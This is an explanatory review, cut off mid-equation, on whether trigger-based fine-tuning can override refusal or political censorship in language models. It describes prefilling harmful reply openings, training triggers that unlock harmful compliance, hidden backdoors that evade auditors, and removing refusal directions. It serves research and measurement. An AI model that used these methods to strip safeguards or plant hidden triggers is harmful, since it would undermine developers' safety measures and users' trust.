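# Can trigger-based fine-tuning override censorship or refusal in language models?

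## What refusal, censorship and triggers are

Companies that build large language models usually train them to refuse some requests. Most models, for example, will decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. Some, chiefly from Chinese developers, also censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests by declining to answer questions about them or giving distorted answers. Trigger-based fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on examples that pair a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, with one sort of answer. The model then becomes likely to give that sort of answer when the trigger appears in the input. In principle, the trigger could make a model state facts that its developer trained it to withhold, or answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether that works in practice depends a good deal on what the earlier training did to the model.

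### From text predictor to assistant

Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers from other fields. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce a refusal on one run and a factual answer on the next.

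Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it, also called parameters) to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. It holds a lot of information, in the sense that it gives high probability to the true continuation of many sentences, but it treats a question as text to continue, so it may answer the question or add more questions.

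Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the base model into a chat model, the kind people meet in an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning: the same next-token prediction as before, now on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People rank alternative answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the kind they preferred. A developer who wants refusals can write refusals into the examples and rank them highly, and a developer who has to follow an official line can do the same with the official line. (Base models produce some refusals too, so post-training need not be the whole source.)

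Post-training uses far less data and computation than pretraining. The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 37.5 billion in post-training, a ratio of more than 200 to one, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while the two main stages of post-training that turned it into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, took about 65. These figures make it plausible that post-training can only steer what a model learned in pretraining, but they don't prove it, since a small amount of training might still erase a fact or add one.

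A chat model receives its input in a fixed layout, the chat format. Special markers show where the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. The markers are ordinary tokens, so the model has to learn what they mean. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, describes this learning as part of supervised fine-tuning. Refusal training also mostly uses the chat format, so refusal might weaken outside it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, gave models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family plain text without the markers and got more true statements about censored subjects. However, their text also introduced an unbiased character for the model to voice, so removing the markers may not explain the whole increase.

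Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model further. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an inner width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition, called an adapter, is a small file that users can attach to the model or remove. People routinely share adapters online, as Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

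### Refusal, evasion and the slanted answer

Writers on political censorship in language models use "censorship" for at least three different outputs. Suppose a user asks what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989. In a refusal, the model outputs a statement that it cannot discuss this. An evasion neither declines nor answers, but changes the subject, for example to the city's economic growth. A slanted answer looks like an ordinary answer but replaces or omits facts to favour an official position. It might state that the authorities restored order after a period of unrest, and leave out that soldiers shot civilians.

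Researchers define these terms differently. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They sorted the results into "hard" censorship (refusals, error messages, canned denials) and "soft" censorship (leaving out or playing down key elements). They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. Evasion is hard to classify in this scheme because a polite change of subject can look like either hard or soft censorship.

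The distinction matters because slanted answers are harder to count than refusals. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese to successive generations of Qwen models. An automated judge scored the models for slant from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Qwen2.5-7B refused one prompt and scored 4.33, Qwen3-8B refused four and scored 4.83, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none and scored 5.00. With so few prompts and a single judge, the scores are rough, but a count of refusals alone would have ranked the most slanted models as the least censored.

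A trigger that stops refusals may therefore leave censorship in place, so an experiment on political topics has to check the facts in the answers. Casademunt and colleagues did this with 90 questions and more than 1,500 reference facts, recording which facts each answer mentioned and which it contradicted. They built the reference list from the answers of a model without this censorship and had another model verify it. This is reasonable, but the list's accuracy depends on those two models.

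Refusal of harmful requests differs from suppression of political facts, although both can produce the same apologetic sentence. The first withholds help with causing harm, while the second withholds information about public events. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests for political suppression by masking the political intent of a prompt and checking whether refusals become rarer. If they do, the politics probably caused the refusal. Overriding refusal only requires the model to comply with a harmful request, but overriding censorship also requires a true answer, because a model can comply with a political question and still answer falsely.

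There is also some evidence that the two behaviours have different internal causes. Frank derived a "direction" for political sensitivity by comparing a model's internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral prompts, and one for harmfulness by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models the two directions were close to unrelated, with cosines near 0 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). In GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers, though it fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts. Only two of the four models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, have much political censorship to locate, so the support for separate mechanisms is thinner than it first appears. Of the other two, one is a Microsoft model that Frank used as a Western control, and the other, Yi-1.5-9B, hardly ever refused a political question. Still,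 the evidence is enough to make it unsafe to assume that a result about harmful requests holds for political facts, or the reverse.

### Triggers, backdoors and open switches

A trigger is an input that makes a model likely to show a behaviour that is otherwise unlikely. As a harmless example, suppose a team fine-tunes a model on ordinary English questions with English answers, and adds some questions that contain a made-up code word and have French answers. Training raises the probability of French tokens after the code word and keeps it low elsewhere, so the model answers in English unless a question contains the code word. The learned link between the code word and French answers is a conditioned association.

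Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, trained language models to switch from English to French when they see a sequence of three Latin words (*Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). They added to the pretraining data 25,600 English texts that contain such a sequence and then continue in French. Each text appeared once, among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new documents with the trigger added, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) switched to French 91.2% of the time and the largest (24 billion) 99.3%. This shows how reliable a learned trigger can be, but it is weak evidence of how easily fine-tuning can install one, because the team planted the trigger in pretraining.

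Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give two reasons for studying a harmless trigger. Training a model on harmful outputs can spoil its behaviour beyond the trigger, and a change of language is easy to measure by comparing the model's scores for French and English tokens. When they shuffled the trigger's three Latin words, five of the six possible orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and only full reversal cut the rate sharply, to about 70%. The model had learned a condition somewhat wider than the exact phrase. This kind of spread, where the behaviour appears without the trigger or on input that only resembles it, is called leakage.

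In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), x is a prompt, t is the trigger, g(x, t) is the prompt with the trigger applied, and θ is the model's parameters. For a target answer y, a working trigger makes p(y | g(x, t), θ) high while p(y | x, θ) stays low. The trigger can be a word, a writing style or a sentence pattern, and Li and colleagues add themes and cues from another language. The test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) were trained to respond to conditions of meaning, such as the subject of the conversation. To keep the condition narrow, their training data included about as many prompts that almost met it, paired with ordinary answers, as prompts that did meet it.

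A backdoor is a conditioned association that someone has planted in a model without its users' knowledge. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user's mistake when the prompt opens with a certain phrase. Khilar measures the attack success rate, which is how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, and clean accuracy, which is how often the model is right without it. A good backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so ordinary use does not reveal it.

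Developers also install switches openly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one model with two modes, which either reasons at length before it answers or responds at once. Users choose between them with a flag in their message or a setting in the chat format. The setting turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes another model family with such modes, found explicit flags more reliable than cues in the format. A documented flag and a secret phrase may work in much the same way inside the model, but they differ in who knows about them. The literature calls the French switch in Gaperon a backdoor, but by that test it is hardly one, because its makers announced it.

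Fine-tuning can also change a model's refusal behaviour without a trigger, which Li and colleagues call "safety alignment drift." In their tests, even harmless training examples could weaken a model's safety training. Casademunt and colleagues saw something similar with political facts, where fine-tuning on a standard set of everyday instructions made Qwen3 models more truthful about censored subjects. These changes are easy to confuse with the effect of a trigger, so researchers who see a fine-tuned model answer a forbidden question with the trigger present also need to ask it the same question without the trigger.

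### Four questions in one

Whether trigger-based fine-tuning can override censorship or refusal is really four questions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each:

- Did the model learn the behaviour in pretraining or later?
- Does the model still hold the suppressed fact?
- Can a trigger switch the behaviour?
- Does the switch last, under new wordings and further training?

If a developer filtered a subject out of the pretraining data, the model may never have learned the facts that a trigger is meant to release. Fine-tuning could teach the model those facts, but the trigger would then only elicit what the new examples had taught. To show that a model had already learned a fact, an experimenter has to elicit it without teaching it. Casademunt and colleagues have evidence of this sort. Their Qwen3 models occasionally gave correct answers without any intervention, and did so more often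 after honesty training that did not cover the censored subjects. For harmful requests, it matters less whether the model had already learned the facts, because researchers mostly want to know whether it will comply.

Auditors test a model by prompting it, so they will miss a behaviour that appears only after a phrase they don't know. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion four-token phrases, too many to try one by one. Khilar did recover part of the phrase from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, though a designer who knows the method can defeat it. Auditors also need ways to bring out facts that a model holds but does not state, and they can try such methods on censored models, which nobody built as test cases.

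Developers who release a model's weights can't control how others train it further, so they need to know how much of its refusal behaviour will survive that training. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" version needs to know whether its answers are now factual or it has merely stopped refusing. A developer who wants a documented switch, such as one that gives vetted researchers fuller answers, needs to know whether it stays off for everyone else.

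## How a trigger can change token probabilities, and how the change is measured

Each token of a reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with an apology will probably go on to refuse, and one that begins with a date and a place will probably go on to describe events. A trigger may therefore only need to make the second kind of beginning more likely, without changing what the model has learned about those events.

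### The opening and the continuation

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, use a standard rule of probability to separate the beginning of a reply from the rest. For a prompt x, the probability that a model writes an opening c and then a continuation y is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model begins its reply with c, and the second is the probability that it continues with y after c. Researchers can measure the second factor separately by prefilling, which means writing c into the model's reply and letting the model continue.

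Wang and colleagues mostly studied mathematics. When they prefilled two tokens in the replies of Olmo-3-7B, a base model, its accuracy on a set of problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed the later tokens little. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly, mainly by changing the probability of the opening.

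Suppose a user asks a chat model about a censored event. The model begins with a factual opening 2% of the time and with a refusal or an evasion the other 98%. It states the key fact in 60% of the replies that open factually and in none of the others, so the probability that a reply contains the fact is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. Now suppose that fine-tuning installs a trigger that raises the probability of a factual opening to 0.90 without changing how often the fact follows each type of opening. With the trigger, the probability that a reply contains the fact is 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is 45 times as high, although the model has learned nothing new about the event.

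If the model never learned the fact, it is more or less guessing, and the fact might follow a factual opening only 0.1% of the time. The same trigger then produces the fact with probability 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009, or less than once in a thousand replies, and the user gets a confident but wrong answer. A trigger can therefore bring out only facts that the model already knows, unless the training also teaches new ones. Even for a known fact, a trigger that works only through the opening can't raise the probability above 0.6.

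Real models sometimes apologise and then answer anyway, so the assumption that the fact never follows an evasive opening is too strict. If the fact followed 5% of evasive openings, its probability would be about 0.061 without the trigger and 0.545 with it, a ninefold increase instead of a 45-fold one.

A trigger's effect also depends on whether it promotes the factual opening or only suppresses the refusal. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of direct changes to the weights of a small model that handles images and text, found that in five of six tasks, removing a bad token promoted the next wrong one. This happens because the softmax function turns a model's scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so when one token loses probability, the others gain it, and the runner-up gains the most. In the example, suppose the 98% consists of 70% refusals and 28% evasions. Removing only the refusals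 would leave about 93% evasions and 7% factual openings, so the fact would appear in only 4% of replies, even though an experimenter who counted refusals would report complete success.

Because the trigger is part of the prompt, it can affect every later token, not just the first few. To test whether it works only through the opening, an experimenter can prefill the same factual opening with and without the trigger and compare how often the fact follows. If the two rates are equal, the trigger has changed only the probability of the opening.

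### How much of a refusal lies in its first words

The main evidence that refusal depends on a reply's opening words comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with another. The researchers then prefilled the replies of both models' base versions with a short refusal. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. A base model has already learned in pretraining that text which starts by declining usually goes on declining, so safety training can produce refusals by raising the probability of a few opening words and leaving most other probabilities unchanged.

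Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models token by token on harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and larger the more they differ. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When they began the Llama chat model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with almost none without those words.

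They suggest two reasons why training has this effect. First, people don't write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise what would come next.

One of their experiments used a trigger and comes closest to directly testing the argument from openings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests, pairing those without the trigger with refusals and those with the trigger with compliant answers. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 90.9% of requests with the trigger and 7.6% without it. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and only weakly restrained later tokens. With the penalty, the rate of harmful replies to requests with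 the trigger fell from 90.9% to 10.9% for Llama and from 82.3% to 1.9% for Gemma. The models learned three harmless tasks about as well with the penalty as without it, so it did not block learning in general. In these two models, the trigger seems to have needed to change the first few tokens to produce harmful replies.

Further training can make refusal less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on artificial examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then breaks off to refuse. Afterwards, prefilled harmful beginnings led to harmful replies in only 3% to 5% of cases. This training lowered the second factor in the formula. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the effect, but a trigger that changed only the opening would be much less effective on such a model.

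These experiments are two years old and use small models, but Wang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a newer one. They prefilled Olmo-3-7B's replies to 200 unsafe requests with various openings. Two openings used the same everyday word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but one led to harmful responses 42.4% of the time and the other 0.2%. An opening therefore has to be defined by its exact tokens, because a person reading the two replies might not notice that they began differently.

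The argument so far concerns harmful requests. It probably also applies to political censorship when the model refuses or openly evades the question, but it is weaker for slanted answers. A slanted account of June 1989 can open with the same date and place as an accurate one and become misleading a few sentences later. Raising the probability of a factual-looking opening would then do little to remove the censorship, because most of it comes later in the answer.

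### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, or chain of thought, before the reply that the user sees, so a refusal can form in the reasoning as well as in the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025; later a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference) tested four such models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. Each model generated five passages of reasoning for each request, and five final replies for each passage. Whether the model complied varied much less once the passage was fixed, which shows that the outcome depended partly on the reasoning, as well as on the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was fixed.

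They then took 32 requests on which the reasoning made the most difference, cut the reasoning passages off after each sentence, and let the model finish each shortened passage ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the outputs of a much larger one, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a second model trained on the same large model's outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined gradually over the passage. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B differ in both size and training, so the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

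In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal activity can indicate whether it will refuse before it writes anything. They trained a simple classifier on this activity in four models at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the final reply would be a refusal. A classifier that saw only the token itself did little better than chance. The predictive signal appeared near the end of the prompt, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

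The two results are compatible. A classifier can do well over thousands of requests because most of them are clear cases, while the reasoning still determines the outcome on borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their 32 requests because the outcome varied. For triggers, both results mean that the relevant opening of a reasoning model's output may be a whole sentence or a fifth of a long passage. The result from Ri and colleagues also means that the visible first word may be a poor guide to whether a trigger has worked.

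The first word can still have a causal effect on the rest of the reply. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 began most replies to harmful requests with a word like "Okay", even when they ended by refusing. Forcing replies to start with a safety-related word cut harmful replies from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. Yang and colleagues also trained a special token to promote refusal without changing the model's weights. At the end of the prompt, it cut harmful replies in the first model to 2%, but a token trained the same way for the start of the prompt had no benefit. Trigger-based fine-tuning does change the weights, so the model can learn to respond to a trigger wherever the training examples place it, which is usually in the user's message, some distance from the reply.

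### The training objective

To install a trigger, the training has to raise the probability of the chosen answers when the trigger is present and keep everything else as it was. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, give a clear version of such an objective. They needed thousands of test models, each with a harmless hidden habit, such as bringing up basketball whenever the prompt starts with a certain code. Their training examples have the correct code, an incorrect code or no code. In general form, the quantity that training minimises is

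L = λ₁ · [−log p_θ(y | x, t)] + λ₂ · KL(p_θ(· | x, t′) ‖ p₀(· | x, t′)) + λ₃ · KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x))

averaged over the examples. Here p_θ is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, t is the trigger, t′ is a wrong trigger and y is the target answer. The first term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The other two terms penalise the model for departing from the original when the trigger is wrong or absent. The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts.

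When Goel and colleagues gave their models the correct code and asked what topic they had been trained on, the answers only partly revealed it. Revealing the topic fully took twenty questions with the code. The researchers conclude that the trained behavior appeared less often than it should have. The penalties may be part of the reason, because correct and incorrect codes look much alike, yet the model is trained to respond to them in opposite ways.

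The first term covers the whole target answer, so it acts on both factors at once:

−log p(c, y | x, t) = −log p(c | x, t) − log p(y | x, t, c)

In the worked example, with natural logarithms, the opening contributes 3.91 to the loss at the start of training and the fact contributes 0.51. Nearly nine-tenths of the loss comes from the opening, so training can reduce the loss much more there. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama on harmful answers. The first few tokens had the highest loss and received the largest updates, and refusals fell sharply within a few steps.

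For the model that lacks the fact, the opening still contributes 3.91, but the fact now contributes 6.91. Training on answers that contain the fact will therefore push the model strongly toward learning it. Afterwards both models may state the fact when the trigger is present, so only a test on facts left out of the training answers can distinguish them.

### Measuring the change

The most direct way to measure the change is to add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a fixed factual answer, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. This method needs no sampling, so it can detect changes in the probability of answers too rare to show up in a few hundred replies.

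The log-probability of the true answer does not show how likely each alternative is, so researchers often use log-odds instead. This can mean the log of p/(1 − p), which compares the true answer with everything else the model might write, or a comparison of two particular completions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models on stories about where a character will look for an object, uses the second method and subtracts the log-probability of one location from that of the other. For a censored fact, this method would compare a true statement with the official false one.

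The two definitions can give quite different numbers. Under the first, the trigger in the worked example raises the log-odds from −4.41 to 0.16, a gain of 4.57 nats. If one particular false answer makes up 30% of the replies without the trigger and 3% with it, the gain under the second definition is about 6.1 nats. Both definitions are valid, but a result in log-odds is hard to interpret unless the experimenter states which one it uses.

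A comparison of the fine-tuned model with and without the trigger is not enough, because the trigger phrase might have had some effect before training. A comparison of the model before and after training is not enough either, because the training might have loosened the model in general. The experiment needs all four combinations. With the numbers of the worked example, and assuming that nothing changes without the trigger, the probabilities of the fact (with log-odds in brackets) are:

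| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.012 (−4.41) | 0.012 (−4.41) |
| After fine-tuning | 0.012 (−4.41) | 0.54 (0.16) |

The trigger's effect is the change in the right-hand column minus the change in the left-hand column, which here is 4.57 − 0 = 4.57 nats. If fine-tuning had also raised the untriggered probability to 0.20, the left-hand column would have risen by 3.02 nats and the trigger's effect would have been only 1.55 nats, even though the triggered answers would look the same.

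Log-odds can also mislead when a probability is tiny. In the model that lacks the fact, the trigger raises the probability of stating it from 0.00002 to 0.0009. The log-odds rise by 3.81 nats, close to the 4.57 nats for the model that holds the fact, yet the first model still almost never states it. An experimenter should report the probabilities alongside the log-odds, and should also prefill a factual opening to measure how likely each model is to state the fact after it. That probability is 0.6 in the model that holds the fact and 0.001 in the model that lacks it.

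### Controls

Testing a wrong trigger shows whether the model has learned the exact phrase or a looser pattern, such as "any odd string at the start of the message". Goel and colleagues used codes of the same form with different digits. This is a demanding control because most of the prompt stays the same. A random word would be easier for the model to distinguish from the trigger, so the model's response would appear more specific to the trigger.

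Ordinary fine-tuning without a trigger shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Casademunt and colleagues found that everyday instruction data can similarly loosen Qwen3's censorship of political facts. The best comparison is a second copy of the model, trained on the same examples with the trigger deleted. If that copy states the censored facts as often as the first one does, the trigger adds only control over when they appear.

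Unrelated facts serve two purposes. Questions about, say, chemistry or French history show whether the training has damaged or shifted the model's other knowledge. Questions about invented events show whether the trigger makes the model truthful or just assertive. A model that confirms a massacre that never happened as readily as one that did has learned to agree with accusations. (This matters particularly for political topics, where a set of training examples may consist entirely of true statements that embarrass one government.)

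Answer length affects both kinds of measurement. The probability of a fixed answer shrinks with every token, so ten tokens at 0.8 each give 0.11 and thirty give 0.001. To compare answers of different lengths, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens. This is sensible, but the average can hide a low probability on the one token that carries the fact, such as a year or a number of deaths, when the other tokens are easy to predict. In free answers, longer replies have more room to mention a fact. To address a similar concern, Wang and colleagues cut replies off at the same number of tokens and scored them again. Their best opening still improved accuracy, and some openings that doubled the length reduced it.

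### Why token scores and free answers disagree

A change in token probabilities doesn't always change what users read. The best evidence comes from model editing, where researchers try to change single facts in a trained model. Many studies there count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) compared this criterion with what models write. An editing method called MEND succeeded in 51.5% of cases when judged by probability, but in only 1.8% when judged by the generated text. For another method, IKE, the rates were 68.8% and 0.4%.

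This is partly because the criterion only compares the probabilities of two answers. If the new fact has a probability of 0.0009 and the old one 0.0005, the edit counts as a success, although the model will nearly always write something else. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), a similar criterion, which compares the average loss on the two facts, is the widely used one.

The other part is teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. The experimenter gives the model the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts every token of the answer in one pass. An early mistake doesn't affect later predictions, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that switching to free generation lowered the scores of every method it tested,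 with the largest drops for the weakest methods.

This problem is especially likely with censored facts. If an experimenter supplies a factual opening and scores only the token that carries the fact, the score in the worked example is 0.6 before and after training, with or without the trigger. That score correctly shows that the model holds the fact, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user sees the fact in one reply out of 83, or that the trigger changes this rate. To measure what users will read, the experimenter has to score the opening too.

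Token scores can also be too low, because a model may state the fact in words that differ from the fixed answer. A judge would count that reply as correct, but the fixed answer's score would stay small. Token scores and free answers can also give different results when two models are compared. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports a pair of models with a clear gap in the probability of reference answers but no clear difference in how closely their free answers matched them. Exact matching of free answers also misses correct replies that are worded differently, which is why some researchers have a stronger model grade the answers, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes.

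Using both methods seems best. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) does this, measuring simple recall with probabilities and assessing free replies with an AI judge. A token score can detect a fact even if it never appears in the free replies, and a fact with a probability of 0.0009 has about a 40% chance of never appearing in a thousand of them. But only free replies show directly what the trigger does for a user.

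### How far to trust the judges

Free-form answers have to be classified, and on political topics AI judges systematically overcount evasion. Frank had a person and several AI models each sort 96 replies into eight categories, including accurate, partly factual, refusal and evasion. The person classified 16% of the replies as political evasion, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 45% that way and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 32%. Of the 43 replies that Gemini classified as evasive, the person agreed on 14. The person classified about half of the other 29 as partly factual and about a fifth as accurate.

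When Frank merged the eight categories into three (invented, not invented, refused), the judges' agreement with the person rose from 54–57% to 87–90%. Agreement also varied by topic, with near-consensus on Tiananmen and splits on the Uyghurs. The human labels are themselves imperfect. A second person agreed closely with the first about evasion in these replies, but much less closely in a separate set of 128 Chinese-language replies. The 96 replies came from models whose internal activity Frank had altered, so the exact ratio may not carry over to models with a trained trigger.

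AI judges tend to mistake partly factual replies for evasion, and this error probably doesn't cancel out when an experimenter compares replies with and without the trigger. Many of a censored model's replies without the trigger are plain refusals, which judges recognise easily, but more of its replies with the trigger will be partly factual, so the judge would make a working trigger look weaker than it is. Checking each reply against a list of specific facts relies less on the judge's impression, and a person can grade a sample from each of the four conditions without knowing which condition a reply came from. A vote among classifiers may be enough to identify plain refusals. Ri and colleagues ran four automated classifiers on every reply and counted a refusal when at least three agreed.

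The number of questions matters as much as the judge. With eight prompts, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 percentage points. Frank saw one model's apparent bias shrink from 88 points to 9 when the set grew from eight prompts to 32.

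## Evidence on where refusal and censorship are learned

The worked example, in which a trigger raised the probability of a fact from 0.012 to 0.54, assumed that the model had already learned the fact and that the opening of the reply was the main obstacle to stating it. These assumptions hold for a real model only if it learned the fact in pretraining and later training did little more than teach the model not to state it. The evidence for this is fairly good for refusals, although base models also refuse. The evidence is weaker for slanted answers, because a model can learn the slant from its pretraining text.

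### Base models refuse too

A 2024 experiment on three pairs of base and chat models showed that base models also refuse harmful requests, although researchers had assumed that refusal came entirely from post-training. The pairs were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is called Vicuna. Each model received 100 harmful requests, and the experimenters counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. The count probably misses some of the base models' refusals, which are less formulaic.

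The experimenters also derived a "refusal direction" from the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, even when the direction came from the chat version. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. In those two families, post-training seems mainly to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

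LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Meta pretrained it on text from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have copied ChatGPT's refusals, yet it refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some only claimed that the model didn't understand or didn't know how, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Removing the refusal direction worked on Vicuna but not on LLaMA 1, its base model. Post-training may have built a largely new refusal mechanism in Vicuna, or LLaMA 1 may be too weak for a clean comparison, since it sometimes repeated the request instead of answering.

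Critics objected that some of these were hardly base models. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, its pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If a base model was pretrained on thousands of assistant replies, its refusals don't show that models learn refusal from ordinary web text.

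Pythia 12B is a better test because its training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt presented them as a bare exchange between a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. The objection therefore explains only part of the 48%. Apologetic refusals are common in ordinary text, and a model that predicts what a polite assistant would say next will sometimes predict one. This kind of imitated refusal depends heavily on the character the prompt describes.

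In a May 2026 comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, the base model was accurate on politically suppressed topics when it completed plain text, but partly evasive in the chat format. So it had learned both the facts and some evasion before post-training, perhaps from assistant-style text in its data. The released chat model received the most slanted score possible on Frank's 16 Chinese prompts. The two tests used different questions, but together they suggest that post-training added most of the slant.

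### Detection and routing

Frank proposes a general account of political censorship in three stages. In the first, detection, the model's internal activity distinguishes sensitive prompts from others. In the second, routing, a learned process links what the model has detected to a kind of reply, such as a refusal, a slanted account or a straight answer. The third is the output itself. On this account, models easily learn detection from general training, while post-training adds the routing without removing the model's factual knowledge.

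Frank points out that the first piece of evidence, the perfect accuracy of linear probes, shows almost nothing. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity on a prompt as a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the prompt by whether the total is positive or negative. Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched neutral ones. In all nine models, the probes sorted the prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer tested.

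In Qwen3-8B, h has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 48 prompts to sort. To reproduce any set of labels y exactly, it has to solve 48 equations of the form

w · hᵢ = yᵢ

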